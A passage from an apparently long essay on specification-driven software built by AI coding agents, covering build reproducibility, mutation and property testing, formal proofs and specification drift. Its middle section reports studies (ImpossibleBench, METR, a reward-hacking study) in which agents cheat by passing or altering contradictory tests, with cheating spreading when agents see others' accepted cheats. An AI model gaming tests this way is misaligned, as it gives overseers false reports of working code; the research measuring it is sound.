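In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) repeated the process with changes to real software at Meta. For each of 72 coding sessions, a model wrote a specification of the finished change from the code and the conversation. Another agent, which had seen neither, then made the change again three times from the specification alone. A score out of 6 combined the results of tests, a list of required behaviors and a model's overall verdict. The three rounds averaged 5.06, 4.87 and 4.99, so overall quality changed very little.

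The average was stable, but only 54% of the changes in the first round passed all three kinds of check. When two attempts at the same change both failed, their code was nearly as similar as that of two successful attempts (0.86 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). Unrelated changes scored 0.18. Paltenghi and Chandra infer that a gap in the specification can lead independent agents to the same wrong program. This fits what Richter and Papadakis found on short problems. But part of the similarity must come from both attempts changing the same existing code to do the same job.

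If the fault is in the text, running the agent again won't help much, but adding the missing facts might. One of the changes was to a tool that deletes old records. The tool had to report failed reads differently from failed deletions, and it could skip a customer only if two lists were both empty. The developer's summary mentioned neither rule, and the program rebuilt from it didn't compile. The program rebuilt from the longer specification, which stated both rules, got a perfect score.

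After failed attempts, Paltenghi and Chandra had a model rewrite the specification up to three times, which raised the average score from 5.06 to 5.74. That increase probably exaggerates the value of rewriting, because they kept the best result for each change. Choosing the best of several attempts would have raised the average even if the specification had stayed the same.

*Zero2Repo* has no repeat runs under identical conditions, but it ran some models in two harnesses, which comes close. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 17 tasks both times, five only once, and one neither time. The harness probably caused some of those five differences and chance the others. Either way, a team that has built a program successfully once can't assume that the next build from the same document will pass every test.

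### New wording, new model

Models used to be quite sensitive to wording. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (Mastropaolo et al., 2023) reworded descriptions of Java functions without changing their meaning, and GitHub Copilot wrote different code in about 46% of cases. *NLPerturbator* (2024) tested the kinds of changes people make by accident, such as typos, and found they lowered models' success rates by about 5% on average and 21% at worst. Both studies used short tasks and models that are now very old.

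Good measurements of whole programs built by current agents are harder to find. McMillan's experiment comes closest, but it varied the position of a rule and the length of its file, not the wording. A rewording can also change the meaning without anyone noticing. For example, "retry up to five times" naturally allows six requests, while "make up to five attempts" allows five.

A new model usually improves the average result. In the repeated-run study *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42 on every run at a high effort setting, while Opus 4.6 had scored between 38 and 42. Its CSS also varied less in length, from 174 to 468 lines. However, the newer model also reasoned for longer, which may explain some of the improvement.

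A new model may also make different choices where the specification leaves them open, and even the same model can do so at a different setting. When GPT-5.5 solved its first *ProgramBench* task, it wrote the program in C at one effort setting and in Python at another, and both versions passed. The program's maintainers would notice the difference even if its users did not.

Scores like these show very little about how the choices a specification leaves open change from one build to the next. In *Zero2Repo*, for example, the hidden tests are supposed to check only behavior that the documents state, so two programs can pass every test and still differ in behavior the documents don't cover. Two builds of the retry sentence could both retry five times but wait different lengths of time between retries. That difference hardly matters for a program nobody has used yet, but it can matter a lot once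 customers rely on the first version.

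## Checking the program against the specification

An agent that often writes a wrong program can still be useful if something reliably rejects the wrong ones. Suppose a share p of an agent's programs is acceptable, and a check passes all of those but catches only a share s of the rest. Among the programs that pass, the acceptable share is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

In the last section, an agent that met each of 200 requirements with 99% probability got the whole program right about 13% of the time. If a check catches half of its bad programs, 23% of the programs that pass are right. That share rises to 60% if the check catches 90% of the bad programs, and to 94% if it catches 99%. With the 99% check, the agent would need about seven attempts on average to produce a program that passes, which costs about $36 at $5 an attempt. Extra attempts can't make up for a weak check, because the share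 of passing programs that are right doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

The formula also assumes that the check misses faults at random. But an agent's tests can repeat its misreading of the text, as with "up to five times", and different agents in the missile experiment made the same geometric mistake. So a check has to be independent of whatever wrote the program, as well as strong.

Without an existing program to compare with, somebody has to turn the description into a check, and in practice it is often the agent.

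### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches errors. A tester makes many copies of a correct program, puts a small deliberate error in each, and runs the tests on these copies, called mutants. For example, if our retry program should send six requests to a server that always fails, one mutant might send five. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

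*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) used this method to measure how well agents can write tests from a specification alone. It used 165 command-line programs from *ProgramBench*, with a median of 679 reference tests each. For each program, a model wrote a specification from those tests; the median length was about 5,600 words. Agents then tried to build and test each program from its specification, and a model revised the text wherever it had caused a failure, until the text caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests.

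Agents also made an average of 74 mutants of each program. Each mutant breaks one requirement and almost nothing else, so 73% of them fail only one reference test. The agents being evaluated saw the specification but not the program, and had six hours to write their tests. Tests that wrongly failed the original program didn't count towards the mutation score. In a separate run, the same agents wrote the program from the same specification.

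| Model | Planted faults its tests caught | Share of its tests that were valid | Reference tests its own program passed | Cost of writing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
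| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

GPT-6 Astra followed the specifications well enough to write programs that passed 92.7% of the reference tests, but its own tests missed half of the planted faults. Most of the tests were correct but checked too little. For example, one specification lets the user search several files at once, and a faulty version of the program ignored the second file. Opus 5 caught this with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one file and missed it. Another faulty version of the same program produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test generated the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands.

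Writing more tests seems to help. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference set contained, and Opus 5 about 9% fewer. More reasoning also raised Sol's score, from 31.3% at its lowest effort setting to 46.5% at its highest, at about five times the cost. Combining the tests of several models helped much less. Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sol together caught 59% of the mutants. By the same count, Opus 5 alone caught 54%.

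Two further experiments with Sol tested whether unclear text was the cause. In one, the agent could also run the original program to see how it behaved in any given case. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could already work out from the text what the program should do, but it still didn't test the cases that would expose a fault.

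The other experiment replaced the refined specification with the developers' documentation for 30 programs that had plenty of it. Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. It wrote 40% fewer tests, and a smaller share of them were valid. Developers write such documentation mainly to help users, so it may not define the program's behavior in every case. But most teams probably give their agents something closer to this documentation than to a specification corrected through several rounds of trial and error.

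These scores don't measure the share of real bugs that the tests would catch. A typical bug may break many things at once and be easier to notice than a mutant selected for failing a single test. But as we saw, most unsuccessful programs in *Zero2Repo* were near misses, and a program that passes 387 of 388 tests has the kind of narrow fault that these mutants imitate. The mutants also don't reproduce the agent's own misreadings of the specification, which its tests are especially likely to share. There is also no human score for comparison. The reference tests' perfect score can't serve as one, because Egashira and colleagues discarded every mutant that those tests missed.

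### A weak test, a strong test and a property

Suppose the author has settled that the retry sentence means one request followed by up to five retries. A strong test connects the program to a server that always times out and checks that the program sends six requests. It is more demanding than a test that checks for three requests to a server that fails twice and then answers.

Both tests describe a single case. A property describes all of them. If the server fails f times before it answers, the program should send

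min(f + 1, 6)

requests, whatever kind of failure occurs each time. Property-based testing generates many random cases and checks that the property holds in each. Here are the results for a correct program and two faulty ones:

| Program | Weak test | Strong test | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 requests, passes | 6 requests, passes | Passes |
| Counts the first request as one of the five | 3 requests, passes | 5 requests, fails | Fails |
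| Allows five retries for timeouts and five more for refused connections | 3 requests, passes | 6 requests, passes | Fails |

The program that counts the first request goes wrong whenever f is 5 or more. If the tool draws f at random from 0 to 9, about half the cases reveal the fault, and a run of ten cases would miss it about one time in a thousand. The program with two separate limits can send up to 11 requests if timeouts and refusals alternate. The strong test never mixes them, so it can't find this fault. An author writing tests one by one would have to think of the mixture, but a tool checking the property can produce it at random if it generates both kinds of failure.

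The method's main weakness is that it tests only the kinds of failure someone thought to simulate. For example, the tests might check that no order is charged twice. If the bank takes no money in any simulated failure, a program that retries payments will pass a million random cases. It could still charge a customer twice if the bank took the money but the confirmation was lost.

*The Science of Deep Specification* (Pierce, 2016) shows how testing a property avoids the problem of badly chosen examples. The program is a tiny compiler that turns arithmetic such as 2 + 2 into instructions for a simple machine. The first tests compare its output with an exact list of instructions, but the exact instructions don't really matter as long as the answer is right. Better tests check the property that running the instructions gives the value of the original expression.

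When multiplying, the compiler mistakenly uses the left-hand number twice. The tests 2 × 2 and 0 × 3 still pass, because the compiler computes 2 × 2 and 0 × 0, which give the right answers. The bug appears only with 3 × 1, which comes out as 9. After fixing it, Pierce states the property for any expression and lets a tool try random ones. The fourth, a long expression, fails. The tool simplifies it step by step to 3 − 0, which makes it easy to see that the machine subtracts in the wrong order.

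Tests like these can also expose faults in the specification. Engineers at Quviq wrote an executable version of AutoSAR, a 3,000-page standard for software in cars, and used it to generate tests. According to Pierce, they found more than 200 faults, and more than 100 of those were inconsistencies in the standard.

### When a test contradicts the text

In *TestSuiteBench*, 3.9% of Opus 5's tests rejected a correct program. Even at this low rate, a set of 600 tests would contain about 23 wrong ones, and an agent that has to make every test pass could succeed only by departing from the specification.

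Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this conflict on purpose in *ImpossibleBench*. They had a model alter the tests in two existing benchmarks, one of short programming puzzles and one of bug fixes in real Python projects. In some tasks, the model changed one expected value. For example, the right answer to one puzzle is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In other tasks, the model added a test that contradicts an existing one. The researchers instructed agents to follow the written task, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong. No correct program can pass the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

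GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. The strict instructions came from many attempts to discourage cheating, and looser ones gave worse results. The table shows the effects of two remedies on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
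|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and call for a person | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and call for a person | Bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Changing only the wording of the instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles but did little on realistic projects. Letting agents end the task worked much better for the two OpenAI models, though less well for Opus 4.1. An agent that had to keep submitting until the tests passed may have had no other acceptable way to finish. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on each failure, raised honest success on ordinary bug fixes from 80% to 83% but also raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

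Hiding the tests from agents nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their scores on those tasks but prevented only some of the cheating. A team could show the agent some tests and hold back others for the final decision, so that the agent still gets some feedback and the team keeps an independent check.

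The exact rates for bug fixes are uncertain. When *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark, it left out 54 of the 348 tasks with a changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alteration had broken the test file. An agent that repairs a broken file isn't necessarily cheating. But even if GPT-5 was wrongly counted as cheating on all those tasks, the corrected rates would still be high.

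Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate on its software tasks than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR was trying to estimate the length of the tasks the model can complete, measured by the time a person needs. According to The Decoder, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five sets of agent tasks had generally increased from one release to the next, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding among other kinds of work, still found a high propensity to cheat in current frontier agents.

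*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that what an agent believes about the check can greatly affect whether it cheats. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against writing code to satisfy that test. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of cases, but in 44% when the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. That statement doesn't permit cheating, and many real projects contain something similar, such as the sample instruction in AGENTS.md to fix errors "until the whole suite is green".

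Examples of cheating in the project had an even larger effect. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of them cheated too. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In these experiments, the agent had a written task and a test that contradicted it, and many models followed the test. Whoever writes the tests may therefore have more control over the program than whoever writes the specification. That is fine if the tests are right, but if an agent misread the specification when it wrote them, later runs can end up treating the misreading as a requirement.

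### What a maintainer would reject

A program can pass every test without cheating and still not be what its owners want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposed judging an agent's change by whether the project's maintainers would merge it into their code. The benchmark comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin.

Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for every task, some of which are blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

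Cognition contrasts FrontierCode's tasks with a typical one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task is to write a faster version of a software library, and its description specifies which functions to include, how to compare values and the minimum speedup (5,000 times). Models have become very good at following such descriptions. FrontierCode's requests are more like what a busy colleague would write, and the agent has to infer the missing details from the project.

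Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at release, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These scores mix partial credit with zeros, so they aren't the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

Some of the criteria cover correct behavior that the request implies but doesn't state. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user literally asked for, and a test for that bug will pass. Other unstated expectations are about the code itself, such as reusing the project's existing functions, following its conventions, and adding tests that would catch a real bug. A duplicate function behaves exactly like the original, so no test of behavior can detect it, but it causes problems later when somebody changes one copy and forgets the other.

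By our standard for reliable control, many of these failures are gaps in the text, because it permits changes that the maintainers would reject. Teams can fill some of these gaps in a context file, and a simple script can check for a few. The rest require judgment, which even maintainers don't always get right the first time. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differs from the project's original pull request, partly because reviews repeatedly found subtle errors in the originals. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security flaw in the project's own code.

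### How a proof binds code to a statement

A proof can cover every case, while tests and reviewers examine only some. Pierce's compiler is small enough to show how. Its compiled code runs on a machine that keeps numbers in a stack and uses only the top ones. The proof must show that for every expression e and every stack s, running the compiled code for e leaves s unchanged, with the value of e added on top.

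The proof follows the way expressions are built. If e is a single number, its code is one instruction that puts the number on top of s, so the statement is true. If e is a sum, its code is the code for the left part, then the code for the right part, then an add instruction. If the statement holds for both parts, running their code puts the left value on s and the right value on top of it, and the add instruction replaces the two with their sum. The same argument works for multiplication. Every expression is either a number or built from smaller expressions in one of these two ways, so the proof covers all of the infinitely many expressions.

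The subtraction bug prevents the proof from being completed. The machine computes right minus left, the proof requires left minus right, and nobody can prove that the two are always equal. Random testing, by contrast, depends on chance to find the bug.

A proof checker is a program, such as Lean or Coq, that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so a model that makes many mistakes can keep submitting proofs until the checker accepts one. In the formula at the start of this section, s is 100% for any program that violates the formal statement, as long as the checker works.

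In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models could take a formal specification and write both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. Most of the tasks required one function and took fewer than 100 lines. At least one of the nine models succeeded on each of 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model had to supply more of the steps itself. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference.

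In August 2026, Claude agents surpassed those results by producing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University whose members helped build the platform for the project, reports that the proof took 11 days and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. It has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the language's main mathematics library.

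Nobody has to read those lines to know what they prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders. The other thing to check is the statement of the theorem, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it matches the one already in Mathlib. Advocates of specifications hope for this same relationship between a short specification and a huge generated product.

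The checker has to be right as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in a newer version. Every user of a checker depends on it not having such bugs, but one fix corrects the problem for all of them.

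Proving properties of large programs is still harder than the Fermat result might suggest. *Vero* (2026) gave agents 43 multi-module software projects and asked for the code and the proofs in Lean. The best agent completed 27, and 10 of the other 16 were not completed by any agent. The benchmark also has few programs in which several things happen at once or the order of events matters, because these were difficult to translate into Lean. A payment whose confirmation gets lost is a problem of that kind, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent could prove our retry program correct.

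### From intent to a formal statement

A proof cannot show whether the formal statement expresses what its author wanted. If the developer formalizes the retry rule as "the program never sends more than six requests", a program that sends none satisfies that statement, just as a function that always returns an empty list satisfied the weak definition of sorting.

Bursuc and colleagues looked for this problem by reading a small random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than what the task's author intended. Models that supplied a trivial program weren't cheating, because the specification allowed it.

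Many of those translations were from one formal language to another, so the original already had a fixed meaning. Bursuc and colleagues had a model translate each specification, ran the result through the new language's tools, sent any errors back for correction, and had a model compare the translation with the source. The tools can reject an invalid statement, but they can't detect a valid one that has the wrong meaning. Prose is harder to translate because it may have several readings and there is no formal original to compare with.

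Few engineers can do this work, which is one reason to have models do it anyway. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) identifies the shortage of people trained in formal specification as a barrier to wider use of tools like Dafny, and studies how models could turn a requirement in ordinary language into verified code. Bursuc and colleagues describe two earlier benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, in which models write the formal specification from documentation before they write the program and its proof. But if one model does all of this, it can misread the requirement at the first step and then produce a valid proof that the program matches the misreading.

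A team can check a formal statement by comparing it with one that experts already trust. This worked for Fermat's theorem, which mathematicians have stated in the same way for centuries, but no library contains a trusted statement of one company's billing rules. A team can also try the statement on deliberately wrong programs. For the retry rule, a good choice is a program that sends no requests. If the statement allows that program, it is missing a requirement. Ordinary tests can help too. Some of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark come with tests, hidden from the model, for checking a program after its proof has passed. If a program has a valid proof but fails such a test, that suggests a mistake in the statement or in the test.

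Attempted proofs can expose the opposite fault, a statement that no program can satisfy. *Vero* uses machine-checked evidence of such faults to correct its own tasks, and *SpecGuard* looks for proofs that a task contradicts its tests.

All of these methods need someone who can recognize the right answer. A developer might formalize "No customer pays twice for one order" as a rule that each order number has at most one charge. But if the shop sends an order in two parcels and charges for each when it leaves the warehouse, the rule forbids the second charge. An agent could then write a program that provably follows the rule but never collects payment for the second parcel. A rule that the charges must never add up to more than the price of the order would allow both payments, but it would also let the shop charge a customer twice for the first parcel if the total stayed below that price. The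 developer has to decide what counts as paying twice before any checker can help.

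## Changing the system without the specification going out of date

Suppose the retry program has passed its checks and customers are using it. The server it calls starts taking longer to restart, so the team wants to raise the limit from five retries to six. The developer can change the specification and have an agent write the program again, or change the code and then update the specification. Either way, the specification and the code can end up disagreeing, and engineers call it drift when that disagreement grows.

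### One change, two routes

| Step | Edit the specification and regenerate | Edit the code and update the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer changes "five" to "six" in the text | The developer or an agent changes the number in the code |
| 2 | An agent writes a new program from the whole text | The team runs the tests |
| 3 | The team runs the tests | Somebody changes the text to match |
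| 4 | The new program replaces the old one | Somebody checks that the text and the code agree |

Drift begins at step 2 if a team regenerates the code and the agent departs from the specification. It usually begins at step 3 when a team edits the code directly, because the program already works by then and nobody has to update the specification. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes this as a silent cycle in which developers put off the update, the tests still pass, and a later agent works from the outdated specification.

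For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, most of whom had seen code and specification diverge. The study distinguishes two faults, using the example of a specification that requires login sessions to end after 30 minutes. The code is wrong if the agent writes 60, but the specification is wrong if the team later chooses 60 and nobody updates it. In both cases the specification has 30 and the code has 60, so comparing the two doesn't show which to correct.

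Regeneration keeps the specification current only if everyone regenerates for every change. One practitioner mentioned urgent fixes made without a specification. The next regeneration could erase such a fix, as often happened to hand edits in model-driven architecture.

The kind of detail in a specification also affects how soon it goes out of date. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, 75% of the specifications with implementation detail named particular classes, functions or library versions. These change whenever somebody reorganizes the code, even if the program behaves as before. A sentence that sets the first delay at one second stays correct after such a reorganization, and it also leaves the agent less to decide at the next build.

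### What a new build decides again

Regenerating the program to change one number gives the agent another chance to settle all seven open choices in the retry sentence. If each comes out differently with probability 0.1, and the choices are independent, the probability that at least one changes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

The figure is illustrative, but it shows why a small edit to the text can produce a large change in the program.

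The specification permits both the old behavior and the new, so the agent has done nothing wrong, but users may depend on the old behavior. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that when a system has enough users, every observable behavior will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. Suppose the old program waits one second before the first retry and one second longer each time, so six waits add up to 21 seconds. If the new build doubles each delay instead, they add up to 63 seconds. A checkout page that gives up after 30 seconds would still have worked with the old delays, but with the new ones it will report a failure while the program is still trying.

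In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) still argues for regenerating the program from the edited specification rather than patching the old program, even though the two programs may have nothing in common structurally. Di Santi's main precedent is GeneXus, a tool whose users maintained a formal description of their data and business rules and didn't read the Cobol or Java it generated. But GeneXus was deterministic, so the same version of the tool would fill a gap in the description the same way every time, while a coding agent may fill it differently.

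To test whether agents can rebuild a program consistently, Di Santi had a model write ten versions of a small program that decides whether a user may perform an action. The model worked from the same specification each time, without access to the other versions, and all ten passed tests that included 1,000 random requests. This is good evidence that agents can consistently rebuild a program whose specification fixes nearly everything a user could notice. The specification didn't change between builds, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when somebody edits it.

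### Holding the old choices in place

A team can keep its tests and run them on every new build. A test that measures the total wait, for example, would have caught the jump from 21 seconds to 63. If tests fix four of the seven choices, the chance of an unnoticed change falls from 52% to 27%. But somebody has to know that a behavior matters before writing a test for it, and because of Hyrum's law, the team often finds out from a complaint.

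Regenerating only part of the program also helps. *AssumptionMiner* does this when a developer rejects an assumption. If the rewritten part contains two of the seven choices, the probability that at least one of them changes is 19%. However, it is hard to find every part that the edit affects. Di Santi accepts partial regeneration but leaves that problem to whoever builds the production system.

Fixed interfaces keep names, arguments and types the same, so rebuilding one part doesn't force changes in others. They wouldn't protect the checkout page from a change in timing, because the page calls the same function whether that function takes 21 seconds or 63.

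A team could also show the agent the old program and tell it to keep everything the edit doesn't mention. But then the agent is in effect editing the code, so the two routes are almost the same.

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested a mixture of this kind in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. 72 people wrote a short Python program with ChatGPT-4o and then received a new requirement, such as a ban on meetings that start after 15:00 on Fridays. Those with a written specification had to update it before revising the code. Only eight of the 72 revisions broke a hidden test that had passed before. Four of the eight came from the 24 people with the most explicit specifications, and two came from each of the other two groups of 24.

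The paper suggests that when a change damages a program, fewer tests break if the specification is explicit. The published averages imply about one broken test per affected program in the group with the most explicit specifications, compared with four or five in the group that filled in a simpler template. But the group with no specification also broke about one, and eight cases are too few to support a conclusion. The most explicit group also had more passing tests that could break, since its first programs passed about 22 of the 33 hidden tests, compared with 11 for the group with no specification.

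### Twenty changes to one project

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens when an agent changes code many times, as happens in real projects, and nobody checks the work in between. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. A model wrote each request from the tests that the original developers added with a change. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, with the code as the previous request left it. It doesn't see the earlier requests or the hidden tests, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded.

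The ordinary pass rate counts a chain as complete if the final program passes every hidden test. The strict rate also requires that every request succeeded at its own step and that no passing test later failed. The last two columns show how often a request succeeded when no earlier requests were still failing and when at least three were.

| Model | Ordinary pass rate | Strict pass rate | Request succeeds, no earlier failures | Request succeeds, three or more earlier failures |
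|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 96.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 93.9% | 69.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 93.2% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 92.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 90.7% | 66.5% |

Averaged over all ten models, the ordinary rate was 51% and the strict rate just under 40%. Much of this loss arises because the success rates of successive requests multiply. An agent that completes 95% of requests on sound code would complete 20 in a row without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if its mistakes never affected later work.

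Unnoticed mistakes in an agent's earlier code made later requests more likely to fail. Requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, so the fall across the last two columns exaggerates the effect. To correct for this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code, where they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with an unnoticed mistake. Who had written the code mattered much less. When an agent's earlier work had passed the hidden tests, later requests succeeded on it only about one percentage point less often than on human code.

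Agents seldom repaired the damage by accident, and only 14% to 33% of failed tests ever passed again. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking behavior that the current request didn't mention, which is unsurprising when the agent can't read the earlier requests. An up-to-date specification would have contained those requests, but BOBA-Bench doesn't test agents with one, so it measures the damage from successive edits but not how much of it a maintained specification would prevent.

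Average completion rose from 51% to 59% when the evaluators told the agent after each failure only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. Agents handled later requests as well on the repaired code as on code that had never been wrong. They couldn't reliably detect failures themselves, since models asked to judge finished work were right only 53% of the time.

### How well architecture documents match the code

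Advocates expect architecture documents to keep a changing system in order, which requires the documents to be accurate. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. A script collected 41,090 references to files and folders and could not find 5.3% of them in the projects. In a reviewed sample of these missing references, fewer than half were real errors, and the rest were mostly examples or paths outside the project. The estimated error rate is therefore only about 2.2%.

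Rules about dependencies were much less accurate. These rules state which parts of a program may import (use code from) which others. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the rules and translated them into lists of folders and forbidden imports, and the first author reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then compared the 184 usable rules with the import statements in the code.

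At least 33 of the rules, or 18%, were already broken when they were written. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in five of 40 rules it reported as intact. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. Only four rules held at first and appeared broken later. So most of these mismatches arose because the rules had never described the code, not because of drift. One Go project bans encoding/json, a standard library, from its business code, which imported it 107 times both when the rule appeared and at the end of the study. In a TypeScript project with a stated plan to remove an interface library, imports of that library fell from 132 to 74.

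An architecture document can therefore describe a project's current structure fairly reliably while its rules describe a design the team only hopes to have. Those rules may still be useful for guiding new code, but an agent may read a ban and then find many violations of it, with no indication of whether the ban or the code is outdated. New violations were rare, at 14 in 7,480 commits that touched code covered by a rule. This is weak evidence that the rules guided anyone, since most of those commits probably had no reason to add a forbidden import.

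### When the instructions and the code disagree

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the code used another, such as print instead of logging for messages. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. In the 160 runs with nothing else added, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code.

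Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. In another 160 runs with this sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, Codex stopped rewriting, and every run passed the tests.

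Xu and Wu explain the result by how the model receives the two sources: the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight than instructions, so that text hidden in a file can't redirect them. This explanation fits the success of the added sentence, which is itself an instruction. It fits less well with the experiments by Saebo and colleagues, in which comments in the code led smaller models to break the rules in AGENTS.md. However, those comments gave privacy or security reasons, which don't come up in a choice between print and logging.

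Following the file can be right, because nothing in these projects showed which source was older. A team that had just decided to adopt print would want what the agents did. The sentence could therefore do harm in a project like the one that bans encoding/json, where it would probably lead agents to import the library again. It is better to write down the status of such rules, for example that new code must not use the library although 107 older uses remain.

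If nobody can correct an outdated rule, deleting it is usually better than leaving it. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents chose the better of two ways to write something, such as storing money in whole cents. Agents chose the better way every time with a correct written standard, 33% of the time with only the existing code as a guide, and never with a standard that specified the worse way.

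An outdated command or file path does less damage, because the agent runs into an error and looks for another way. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents 22 bugs to fix in three real projects whose instruction files were out of date, and the agents fixed nearly all of them. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but never used an outdated file location in 84 runs on bugs that didn't require that file. The test command was more worrying. It named a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran, but the way agents shortened the output made the command appear to succeed. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix tested nothing.

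Correcting the command saved Sonnet about two tool calls per run, but deleting it saved none because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests.

### Catching drift and repairing it

The simplest automatic check looks for names in a document that no longer exist in the code. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing checker on context files from 356 projects and found possibly outdated references in 23% of them. One of the researchers read 50 of these references and found that 64% were in fact outdated. That is accurate enough to pick out references for a person to review, but a team that blocked every change with a warning would often block good ones.

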